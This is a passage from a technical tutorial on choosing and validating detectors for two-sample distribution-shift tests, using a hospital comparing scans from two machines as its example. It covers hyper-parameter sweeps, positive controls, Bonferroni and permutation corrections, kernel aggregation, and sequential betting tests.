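To find a safeguard, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can run searches with any settings and delete inconvenient logs. Let *p* be a conclusion such as "heavy-ball momentum beats Adam". A procedure is safe for a time budget *t* if

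not (◇ₜ B*p* and ◇ₜ B¬*p*),

where B*p* means that the researcher concludes *p*, ¬*p* is the opposite of *p*, and ◇ₜ means that the demon can bring something about in an average time of at most *t*. In other words, a demon with that budget must not be able to produce whichever of the two conclusions it prefers.

Their defence uses random search, which draws each combination of hyper-parameters from a chosen distribution. The researcher considers only a single log of K × R trials, splits it into R groups of K trials, and draws a conclusion from each group separately. If all R groups agree, the researcher accepts the conclusion. Otherwise the researcher concludes nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is safe if

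R ≥ √(*t* e^(γK) / K).

Here *t* is measured in trials, and γ limits how much the allowed distributions can differ. No event may be more than e^γ times as probable under one allowed distribution as under another.

Suppose that K is 10, γ is 0.1 and the demon can run 10,000 trials. R is then 53, so an honest researcher needs 530 trials. Whichever distribution the demon picks, at least one of the two conclusions has at most a 0.73 probability in each group. The chance that all 53 groups support that conclusion is at most about 1 in 16 million.

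This guarantee prevents contradictory conclusions, but Cooper and colleagues stress that it doesn't show which algorithm is really better. If γ is 1 instead of 0.1, the formula requires about 47,000 trials, more than the demon's budget. If one allowed distribution includes values that another excludes, γ is infinite. The theorem therefore protects against uneven sampling within an agreed range, but not against a range that omits the best values, which is why Adam lost in the original comparison.

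Their own experiment used a looser version that the theorem doesn't cover. They trained 200 networks with each optimiser, then repeatedly drew 11 logs at random and recorded the majority verdict. In 83.2% of 10,000 rounds, the verdict was that heavy-ball momentum does not beat Adam, and in 78.8% it was that plain gradient descent does not beat Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would accept both statements, one who required 80% would accept only the first, and one who required 90% would accept neither. All the rounds reused the same networks, so they measure how stable the verdict is but add no new evidence.

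### A procedure for a sweep

For the hospital's shift test, the engineers could work in this order:

1. State the claim, including which models it covers.
2. List the settings that it should not depend on.
3. Fix the range of each setting in advance.
4. Vary optimisation and capacity separately.
5. Repeat each combination with several seeds.
6. Run a positive control for each combination.
7. Report every result, including runs that failed.

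The claim determines how much work the other steps involve. The claim "No image network that we might install can tell the machines apart" requires a wide sweep, while a claim about one trained detector requires almost no sweep. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the 2017 finding might have held up if it had covered only small values of ε.

The list in step 2 should include settings left at their software defaults, as ε was. For a shift test, it would normally include the architecture, image resolution, optimiser, learning rate, regularisation, training length, seed and data split.

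For step 3, Cooper and colleagues recommend ranges wide enough to include values at which performance starts to degrade. If the best value is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie beyond it. They first searched for ε between 10⁻¹² and 10¹², then narrowed the range to between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². The hospital's engineers could choose their ranges using artificial shifts, so that they don't adjust them after seeing the real comparison.

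Step 4 separates the limits of a model class from failures of training. The engineers would first keep one architecture and vary the optimiser, learning rate and training length. They would then repeat that search for each new architecture. If they reused a learning rate that suited a small network, a larger network might train badly, and they might wrongly conclude that capacity made no difference. Cooper and colleagues faced a similar problem with Adam, because a larger ε makes every step smaller. They therefore increased the learning rate in proportion.

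### Positive controls

A detector that is right 51% of the time may have failed to train, or there may be nothing for it to find. To tell which, the engineers can split a set of old scans into two random groups and alter one group in a known way, for example by blurring its scans slightly. They then train the detector from scratch on these groups, using the same settings and number of scans as the real test. They should also try two unaltered groups, on which the test is expected to raise an alarm about 5% of the time.

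Suppose two detectors give these results on 200 held-out scans:

| Detector | Accuracy on the planted blur | Accuracy on old and new machines | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 51% | No evidence either way |
| B | 65% | 51% | Evidence against a difference as easy to detect as the blur |

Detector A missed a difference that was certainly there, so its failure to find one in the real data means little. If detector B is right 65% of the time when the machines differ that visibly, its power is 0.997, and a negative result is almost 300 times as likely without such a difference as with one. But the 65% is only an estimate from 200 scans. If the true figure were 58%, the factor would be less than 4. The hospital has plenty of old scans, so the engineers should measure accuracy on the planted blur with thousands of them. They can also weaken the blur gradually to find the smallest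 one that the detector reliably picks up.

A control like this covers only the kind of difference the engineers planted. For example, the 96-pixel detector in the retinal study would have passed a control for image quality but still missed most shifts in patients' sex. The engineers should therefore plant several kinds of difference, including some subtle ones.

Khurana's research poster *Neural Network Two-Sample Testing* uses an artificial problem that would make a demanding control. Each item is a list of 20 numbers from one of two overlapping clusters. Under P, the numbers within each cluster are uncorrelated. Under Q, the first two numbers have a correlation of 0.5 in one cluster and −0.5 in the other. These correlations cancel out overall, so P and Q have the same means and covariances. Logistic regression would stay at chance even if it could use the squares and products of the numbers,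 for much the same reason as in the XOR example. Khurana trained small neural networks on 6,000 items from each distribution and tested them on 1,000 more from each. With training, the networks' power rose much faster than their alarm rate did when P and Q were identical.

Training error fell in both cases, so a falling training error on the real comparison is no substitute for a positive control.

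### Training length

An analyst also chooses when to stop training. Khurana, Cheng and Cloninger (2024), in *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis*, calculate how long a detector must train before it can detect a given difference. Their network learns to output +1 for items from P and −1 for items from Q. With unlimited data and training, the best output for an item *x* is

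*f\**(*x*) = (*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)),

which is zero wherever the two distributions are equally likely to produce the item. The test statistic is the network's average output on held-out items from P minus its average output on held-out items from Q.

The neural tangent kernel describes how much a training step on one item changes the network's output for another. This kernel stays almost constant early in training, so the target function *f\** can be treated as a sum of patterns that the network learns independently. After time *t*, the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of a pattern with learning speed λ. At *t* = 1, it has learned 63% of a pattern with λ = 1 but only 1% of a pattern with λ = 0.01. The network often learns broad, smooth patterns fastest, so an analyst who stops training early may detect a general change in brightness but miss a change in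 fine texture.

Some differences between distributions show up almost as soon as training starts. Khurana and colleagues give an example with two normal distributions that differ only in their means. A linear network that initially outputs zero for every item begins to separate them after a single training step.

Let *t*⁻ be the time the statistic takes to reach a chosen level when the distributions differ, and *t*⁺ the time it takes when they don't. The main result is that if enough of the difference consists of patterns the network learns quickly, *t*⁻ is shorter than *t*⁺ by at least a fixed margin, with high probability. Between those two times, the statistic exceeds the chosen level only if the distributions differ.

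The engineers can't calculate when this period begins and ends, because that depends on the difference they are looking for. They don't need to know this to control false alarms, because a permutation test on held-out scans does that however long training lasts. But the test may lose power if they stop training too early, or train for so long that the network over-fits. They should therefore try several training lengths on the planted differences and fix the length, or a stopping rule, before the real test.

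### Four patterns of results

The results are easiest to interpret when all the detectors agree. If they all find a difference, the choice of model hardly matters, as in the dataset-guessing experiments. If none finds a difference and all have passed their positive controls, the engineers have good evidence against differences like the planted ones. The detectors may still all miss the same kind of difference. For example, if every network received images resized to 96 × 96 pixels, trying ten architectures could not recover the detail that resizing had removed.

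If only the high-capacity detectors find a difference, it is probably real but complicated. The smaller detectors' results don't count against it, because they would probably have missed it. The engineers should check that images of the same woman don't appear in both the training set and the held-out set, since a large network could recognise her. They should then find out what the detectors rely on, because a trace of image compression and a change in the appearance of breast tissue could both produce this pattern but would call for different responses.

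When only one optimiser produces a successful detector, the others probably failed to train, perhaps because the range of learning rates didn't suit them. The architecture can't be the reason, because every optimiser searched the same model class. If the others also fail on the planted differences, the engineers should retune them. If they pass, the one positive result may be a false alarm and needs confirmation on new scans.

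The engineers need the accuracies to tell why results vary with the seed. If the accuracies cluster just above chance, the test probably lacks power. For example, with 55% accuracy and 200 held-out scans, ten repetitions with fresh scans would give about four alarms. More held-out scans would show whether low power is the cause.

If instead some runs succeed and others fail completely, training is unstable. Cooper and colleagues' 200 heavy-ball runs included dozens with 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes, while many others reached about 92%. Two runs with the same learning rate (0.65) and momentum (0.66), when rounded to two decimal places, scored 10.00% and 92.06%. An engineer who trained only one network with these settings could have drawn the wrong conclusion about them.

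### Multiverse analysis

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken had already described this problem as a "garden of forking paths", in which researchers make reasonable choices after seeing their data, such as which participants to exclude. Other data would have led to other choices, so the usual p-value is misleading even if the researchers ran only one analysis. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. A specification curve sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and marks which choices produced each one.

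Samuel Bell and colleagues brought the method to machine learning in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022). Learning rates and many other settings are continuous, so nobody can try every combination. Instead, they fit a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the results so far. It predicts the outcome for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, which helps them choose the next run. They aim to map how the result depends on the settings, whereas an ordinary hyper-parameter search looks only for the best settings. One of their case studies was the dispute over Adam and other adaptive optimisers.

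In a typical multiverse analysis, every specification should be a reasonable way to estimate the same effect, so the middle of the specification curve is a sensible summary. In a sweep of shift tests, the middle can be misleading because detectors vary greatly in what they can find. On the four XOR points, 20 logistic regressions with different penalties would all score about 50%, while one decision tree would score 100%. The median would be about 50%, although the distributions don't overlap. A specification curve for a shift test should therefore show each detector's result on the planted differences beside its result on the real data.

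### Two examples from 2026

In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that warns when a robot is about to fail at a task. It tracks how varied the robot's actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions relate to changes in what the robot observes. A small recurrent network turns each of these signals into a probability of failure.

Across five combinations of network width (32 to 256 units) and dropout, the AUC stayed between 0.818 and 0.839 on a transfer from one robot-control model to another, and between 0.852 and 0.910 on a transfer from simulation to a real robot. Neither width nor dropout had a consistent effect.

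This is good evidence about width and dropout, but other choices mattered much more, so a sweep of width alone would have made the method look more robust than it is. The detector calculates its signals over a sliding window of recent time steps. The AUC was between 0.875 and 0.915 for windows of up to 40 steps, but fell to 0.683 with 50 steps. Results also depended on the type of model used to interpret the signals. For one robot-control model, logistic regression on a signal that measures how strongly actions depend on observations gave a balanced accuracy of 0.55, where chance is 0.5. A recurrent network, which can follow the signal over time, reached 0.82.

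Yang and colleagues also publish the grid they searched for each method and the settings they selected, so readers can judge whether the comparison was fair. The grids range from 8 combinations for one competing method to 48 for several others, with 24 for their own method.

Someone who can't run a sweep can make a narrower claim. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether an image classifier's likely mistakes could be detected better by combining its confidence with distances between images' internal features. Adding the distances lowered the AUC for detecting errors from 0.924 to 0.881. Gogulapati fixed 315 combinations of scoring method, threshold and amount of calibration data in advance, but trained only one network on one dataset. The paper limits its findings to "this classifier, seed and dataset" and lists as an untested hypothesis that the ordering would be the same with other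 seeds, datasets and architectures. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the drop in AUC, but Gogulapati points out that this doesn't include variation between training runs.

### Cost, and whether weak models should count

Sweeps can require many training runs. Cooper and colleagues trained 600 networks to compare three optimisers on one task, and DomainBed required 58,000. But detectors are often small. Gogulapati's classifier, an 18-layer ResNet, took 47 minutes to train on a single older graphics card, so ten seeds would take about eight hours. For a detector with a similar training time, that is modest compared with the laborious re-validation that a hospital hopes to avoid. A full sweep may be impossible for a very large model, in which case the engineers should make a narrower claim. If they can do only a few runs, they should vary the settings most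 likely to change the answer. In several experiments described earlier, data augmentation, training length or the seed mattered more than the choice between two modern architectures.

Negative results from weak detectors should not count as evidence that no difference exists. A detector that misses the planted differences would probably give a negative result whether or not there was a real one, so ten such detectors should not outweigh one well-confirmed detection. The engineers should decide before the real test what a detector must find for its negative result to count. They should still report the detectors that fall short, so that readers can see how many they tried.

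Weak models matter for other claims. If a linear detector finds the difference, the difference must be fairly simple. If the hospital runs a small classifier, that classifier's performance on the new scans matters even if a larger model would perform better. A positive result from a weak detector can also be valid, provided the engineers correct for the number of detectors they tried.

### Why a sweep cannot prove that it was exhaustive

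After a careful sweep with negative results, the engineers might want to prove that no better detector exists. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, show that this is difficult even for a single model class. Any trained model's error on held-out data gives an upper limit on the lowest error in the class. But the engineers need a lower limit, which must hold for every model in the class, including those they never trained.

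For simple classes of models, we can calculate a lower limit on the true error of the best model in the class. Suppose every straight line misclassifies at least 25% of the scans in a sample. Multiplying 25% by 0.05 gives a lower limit of 1.25% on the true error of the best line, with 95% confidence and no assumptions about the distribution. Müller and colleagues also give a tighter limit that approaches the observed 25% as the sample grows. Both limits require the smallest error of any model in the class on the sample, which is often impractical to compute. The error of one trained model isn't enough, because another model might do better.

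For very flexible classes, no method works. Suppose that the class can fit N labelled scans perfectly, and that the engineers have a sample of *n*. If a method's lower limits are valid with probability 1 − α for every possible distribution, the probability that it gives a limit above zero is at most

α + *n*² / (2N).

With 1,000 scans, a model class that can fit 10 million, and α = 0.05, this is 10%. A method that ignores the data and reports a positive limit 5% of the time would do almost as well.

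To see why, suppose only 10 million scans exist, each labelled with the machine that produced it. The class can fit them all, so it contains a perfect detector for them. A random sample of 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of containing the same scan twice. If no scan repeats, the engineers could not tell the sample from one drawn from an unlimited population in which no good detector exists.

Between these extremes, where a class can fit the sample but not a sample much larger than *n*², the answer depends on the class. We can sometimes show that no model in the class is perfect, even though one fits the sample perfectly.

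These limits apply to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. The engineers can conclude more if they have good reason to assume that any difference between the machines would be at least as easy to detect as the planted blur. The results from the detectors that found the blur are then strong evidence that the machines are alike. But the reason for that assumption has to come from knowledge of scanners and breast tissue, not from adding more detectors to the sweep.

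## Controlling false alarms when many models are tried

Each detector in a sweep is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the hospital's two machines produce identically distributed scans, and the engineers try twenty detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the detectors' errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Engineers who reported only the detector with the strongest evidence of a difference would therefore have a false alarm rate of 64% rather than 5%.

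### The cost of a simple correction

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the twenty detectors needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But with 200 held-out scans, the accuracy a detector must reach rises from 55.8% to 59.9%. By the power formula given earlier, a detector that is right 60% of the time has a power of about 0.51, down from 0.89. Getting back to 0.89 would take about 400 held-out scans.

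The correction is stricter than necessary when detectors make the same mistakes, and detectors tested on the same scans usually do. If the held-out scans from the new machine include several unusually dark ones, every detector that relies on brightness will look better than it is. When P = Q and a coin toss decides which machine takes each scan, the correlation between two detectors' held-out accuracies is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the probability that they give the same answer. Detectors that agree on 90% of scans therefore have a correlation of 0.8. If every pair among the twenty agrees that often, the chance of at least one false alarm without any correction is about 19% rather than 64%. A significance level of about 0.009 for each detector would reduce that chance to 5%, and the 60% detector would then have power of about 0.68.

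Correlation also makes agreement between detectors weaker evidence of a shift. If 15 of the 20 detectors reject "P = Q" on the same 200 scans, those rejections aren't independent, because one unrepresentative sample could have caused them all. Testing a fresh set of scans would be a better check than adding another 15 networks.

### Searching for a detector or checking a verdict

Engineers may try twenty detectors to find one good enough to detect a difference between the machines. Since they will make only one claim, that the machines differ, they need a single test whose false alarm rate accounts for all the detectors they tried.

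Someone may instead already have a verdict and want to know whether it depends on the model. The outcome of this robustness check is the full set of results across models. Reporting only the smallest p-value would amount to searching for a rejection without correcting for the number of models tried. Using only the largest would keep false alarms below 5%, since all twenty detectors would have to reject, but a single badly trained network could then hide a real difference.

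A correction meant for a search can also make negative results from a check weaker evidence. For the earlier detector, which was right 65% of the time on a planted blur, a failure to reject at the 5% level is almost 300 times as likely without a difference of that size as with one. At a level of 0.0025, the test's power falls from 0.997 to 0.93 and the factor falls to about 15. The engineers can use the same runs for both the search and the check if they decide in advance which procedure will give the overall p-value, and report the individual results uncorrected and in full.

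### Search in one half of the data, test in the other

Choosing a detector and testing it on the same data defeats the test. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that a kernel chosen in this way rejects the null hypothesis "far too often". The simplest remedy is to confine the search to the training data:

1. Split the scans into a training half and a held-out half.
2. Try any number of architectures and settings within the training half, and compare them by cross-validation.
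3. Choose one detector and stop changing it.
4. Test it once on the held-out half, at the ordinary 5% level.

This needs no correction, because the held-out scans did not influence the choice. The guarantee no longer holds if the engineers dislike the result, go back to step 2 and reuse the same held-out scans.

*AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) uses AutoGluon for step 2. This program trains, tunes and combines many kinds of model within a time limit, which was five minutes by default in the paper's experiments. The resulting model gives each item a score, and the test statistic is the difference between the average scores of the two held-out samples. A permutation test on these scores requires no retraining, so thousands of shuffles take very little computation.

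An automated search needs a criterion for ranking candidates, and Kübler and colleagues prove that ordinary squared error is a good one. Label items from P 1 and items from Q 0, with equal numbers of each. Once a score has been rescaled to fit these labels as well as possible, its average squared error is

1 / (4(1 + SNR²)),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the difference between the two average scores divided by a measure of their spread. The test's power is approximately Φ(SNR√*n* − *z*) for *n* held-out items, so the model with the lowest error on new data also has the highest power. A model that always outputs ½ has an error of 0.25. An error of 0.24 looks barely better, but it corresponds to an SNR of about 0.2 and a power of 0.89 with 200 held-out scans, the same as for a detector that is right 60% of the time.

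They tested the method on the artificial shifts that Rabanser and colleagues had applied to MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the proportion of shifts detected for different numbers of new images, counted before the split.

| Test | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML, using scores | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| AutoML, using only the predicted sample | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
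| Classifier with a fixed architecture | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Deep kernel with a fixed architecture | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| MMDAgg, which combines many simple kernels | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of the search, because both tests use only a yes-or-no prediction. With 200 images, the search raised the detection rate from 0.28 to 0.49. Some of that gain may come from combining several models rather than finding the best one, but an analyst gets both benefits from the same software.

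The results also depended on how the images were represented. When Kübler and colleagues gave AutoGluon the output probabilities of a pretrained image classifier, it detected slight noise in only 3% of tests with 10,000 images, compared with 80% when it was given the pixels. But with 100 images, it detected a missing class in 77% of tests using the output probabilities and 50% using the pixels. The search over models should therefore also include the choice of representation.

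The main drawback of this remedy is that data used for training can't be used for the test. Kübler and colleagues recommend splitting the data into equal halves, but say that this is generally not the best split. *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to avoid the split when related data are available. A network is trained on an auxiliary dataset, both samples are passed through it, and their average features are compared. A poorly chosen auxiliary dataset lowers the test's power but doesn't cause false alarms. The hospital could, for example, train a network on scans from other hospitals that own both machines and keep all its own scans for the test.

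### Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search

Engineers with few scans may prefer to use all of them for both searching and testing. They can do this by finding out how well the same search performs when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the search on the real data and record the best detector's result.
2. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among all the scans.
3. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data, including training, tuning and selection, and record the best result.
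4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled results at least as good as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

If P = Q, the real labels are just another random arrangement, so the real result is no more likely to rank near the top than any shuffled result. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) point out in *MMD-FUSE* that the underlying theorem holds for any statistic and any number of shuffles. The statistic could even be the best of twenty cross-validated accuracies, with every scan used for both training and testing. The test requires no assumption about correlation, because the shuffled searches have the same correlations as the real one.

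The test takes a lot of computation. With *B* shuffles, the p-value can't be below 1/(*B* + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles. Twenty detectors would then need 400 training runs, including the unshuffled ones. If each run takes 47 minutes, as it did for Gogulapati's 18-layer network, the test would occupy one graphics card for 13 days. With 199 shuffles, which would give a more stable result, it would take over four months.

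If the engineers have trained all twenty detectors on a separate training half, they can preserve the guarantee with almost no computation. They only need to shuffle the held-out labels repeatedly and record the highest of the twenty accuracies each time. In the example where detectors agree on 90% of scans, this would give an accuracy threshold of about 58.3%, compared with 59.9% under the Bonferroni correction.

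The other shortcut, which Biggs and colleagues emphasise, is to run any step that ignores the labels only once. The engineers could pool the old and new scans and train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, without using the labels that record which machine took each scan. Shuffling those labels would not change the network, so the engineers would not need to retrain it after each shuffle.

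### Combining many kernels

Kernel tests are well suited to shuffling because they may need no training. The analyst computes the similarity of every pair of items once per kernel, and each shuffle only regroups these similarities.

*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses this to test with many kernels at once. Its method, MMDAgg, computes the maximum mean discrepancy with each kernel on all the data and rejects "P = Q" if any kernel's value exceeds that kernel's threshold. It sets the thresholds by searching for the highest significance level that the kernels can share while the combined false alarm rate stays at 5%. This takes one set of shuffles to find each kernel's threshold and another to estimate the combined rate. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), for instance, uses 1,999 shuffles in each set.

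Schrab and colleagues combined up to 12,000 kernels and saw no loss of power, probably because many of the kernels were nearly duplicates, since a small change in the length-scale hardly changes the result. MMDAgg's thresholds account for this overlap, whereas a Bonferroni correction is just as strict for near-duplicates as for unrelated kernels. Correcting for 12,000 tests that way would reduce the power in the hospital's example from 0.89 to about 0.05.

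MMD-FUSE combines the kernels into one number, so it needs only one set of shuffles. The obvious choice would be the largest discrepancy, but *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) notes that the maximum keeps growing as the analyst adds kernels, relevant or not, and that different kernels produce values on different scales. MMD-FUSE divides each value by a measure of that kernel's scale and then takes a soft maximum,

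(1/λ) log( average over kernels of e^(λ*m*) ),

where *m* is a kernel's rescaled value. Suppose one of twenty kernels gives a value of 1 and the others give 0. The soft maximum is 0.08 for λ = 1, close to the plain average of 0.05, and 0.70 for λ = 10.

These methods make good use of small samples. In the table above, MMDAgg does better than AutoML with 20 images but worse with 200 or more. However, the analyst must choose the kernels beforehand or without using the labels. A kernel trained to tell old scans from new ones still requires a data split.

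Training many kernels may not help much either. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that kernels optimised on the same data can become so similar that combining them adds little. They therefore reward differences between kernels, but report that a more varied collection may contain weaker kernels. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) also uses a statistic that accounts for the relationships between kernels, and reports more power than MMDAgg for a range of differences between distributions.

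### Betting on the next scan

The remedies so far assume a fixed batch of data. But a hospital that receives scans every day may want to test again each week with a larger sample and an improved detector. Repeating an ordinary test raises the false alarm rate, even if the new data are independent, because each repetition is another chance to cross the threshold.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, replace the repeated tests with a betting game:

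1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Train a predictor on all the scans so far. For the next scan, it gives a number *g* between −1 (certainly new machine) and +1 (certainly old machine).
3. Choose a fraction λ of the wealth to bet.
4. Look up the machine, with *W* = +1 for old and −1 for new, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ*Wg*.
5. Reject "P = Q" if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Otherwise, add the scan to the training data and return to step 2.

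If P = Q and old and new scans are equally likely, *W* is a fair coin toss independent of the scan. The wealth is then as likely to rise as to fall by the same amount, whatever *g* and λ are. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1/20. The engineers can therefore retrain the model after every scan, switch to another architecture or stop whenever they like, as long as they fix each prediction and bet before they learn which machine took the scan.

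Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time, always gives +1 or −1, and bets 20% of its wealth on each scan. A correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. The logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or 0.020 per scan, so the wealth takes about 149 scans to grow from 1 to 20. A detector that is right 55% of the time would need about 600 scans with its best bet size, 10%. A detector at chance gains nothing on average.

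### Sharing the stake among twenty detectors

If the engineers don't know which of twenty detectors will work, they can give each one a twentieth of the stake, let it bet separately, and add up the results. The sum of fair games is fair however strongly the detectors are correlated, so the total only has to reach 20.

If nineteen detectors lose almost everything, the remaining one must reach the required total alone from a starting stake of 1/20, so it has to multiply its stake by 400 instead of 20. For the 60% detector, this takes about 298 scans, twice as many as before. A single detector tested at Bonferroni's level of 0.0025 would need the same factor of 400. But if five detectors do equally well, each has to multiply its stake by only 80, which takes about 218 scans, and if all twenty do, a factor of 20 is enough.

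The search can also take place inside a single betting game. *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (Pandeva, Forré and colleagues, 2023) updates a neural network after each batch of data and allows any method of model selection, including cross-validation. The engineers could compare all twenty detectors on past scans and bet on the next batch with whichever had done best so far. This would avoid dividing the stake, but they might lose some of it while they had too little data to choose well. In an experiment with rotated handwritten digits, the paper's test had much more power than four separate classifier tests with a Bonferroni correction.

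*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, March 2026) studies a different situation, in which a classifier is trained once on historical data and then monitors a stream. The paper derives a lower bound on the worst-case probability that a test is still undecided after *n* items when there is a difference. The bound is lower for a richer family of classifiers, and the choice of family affects it less as the training data grow. This doesn't prove that a richer family detects differences sooner in practice, because a lower bound can fall without any actual test improving.

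Their test also requires more of the classifier than Podkopaev and Ramdas's does. It bets on how often the classifier gives each label, so its control of false alarms depends on the classifier giving unshifted data the label "unshifted" more often than any other label.

Hsu and Shekhar also combined two networks of different sizes. With 10% of the weight on the smaller network and 90% on the larger, the test stopped sooner on average than with a single classifier. They chose these weights knowing that the larger network was better, which an analyst would not normally know. They suggest adapting the weights to the results but leave the analysis for future work. Recalculating the weights can wrongly increase the combined wealth. If two detectors start with equal weights and their wealth moves to 1.5 and 0.5, their weighted average is still 1, but putting all the weight on the first would raise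 it to 1.5 without another bet. The analyst has to move the existing wealth of 1 to the better detector instead.

The size of each bet affects how soon the test can stop. Many methods set it from the history of wins and losses, which includes bets made when the predictor had seen very little data. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, November 2026) proposes judging the current predictor instead. The method leaves out each past observation in turn, rebuilds the predictor from the rest and calculates what a bet on the omitted observation would have won. It then chooses the bet size that would have made the wealth grow fastest over all these trials.

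With a further rule that limits bets while the estimates are uncertain, this strategy matched or beat the others in most comparisons, and on some problems its power exceeded that of two standard strategies by more than five percentage points. The problems included telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1. The experiments used kernels, for which leaving out one observation takes little extra computation. With a neural network, leaving out each past observation in turn would normally mean retraining every time. Xu and colleagues also chose each kernel's length-scale to suit a competing strategy, which makes the comparison conservative, but engineers monitoring a real data stream would have to choose the length-scale before seeing the results.

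### Which remedy to use

| Remedy | Data | Computation | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | With 20 detectors, about twice as many held-out scans for the same power | One training run per detector | No detector passed a strict threshold |
| Search in the training half | Often half the scans go to the search | One search and one quick test | The chosen detector found no difference; the others had no final test |
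| Shuffle and repeat the search | Every scan can serve both purposes | At least 20 complete searches | The search did no better than on most sets of shuffled labels |
| Combined kernels | Every scan serves in the test | Thousands of quick shuffles, often no training | No difference visible to these kernels; a trained network might still find one |
| Betting | Fewer scans for obvious differences, more for subtle ones | Regular retraining | Not enough evidence so far; the test can continue |

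For a single large batch of scans, searching in the training half is usually the best choice, because it allows any kind of model and adds little computation beyond the search itself. With a few dozen scans, combined kernels or a network trained elsewhere would waste less data. Betting suits a hospital that has both machines running and wants to keep checking.

Whichever remedy the engineers choose, the positive control has to test the whole procedure, not just the winning detector. They should add the blur to old scans, run the search, selection and correction from the beginning, and repeat this with different random samples. The share of trials in which the procedure detects the blur is the power to use when interpreting a negative result on the real machines.
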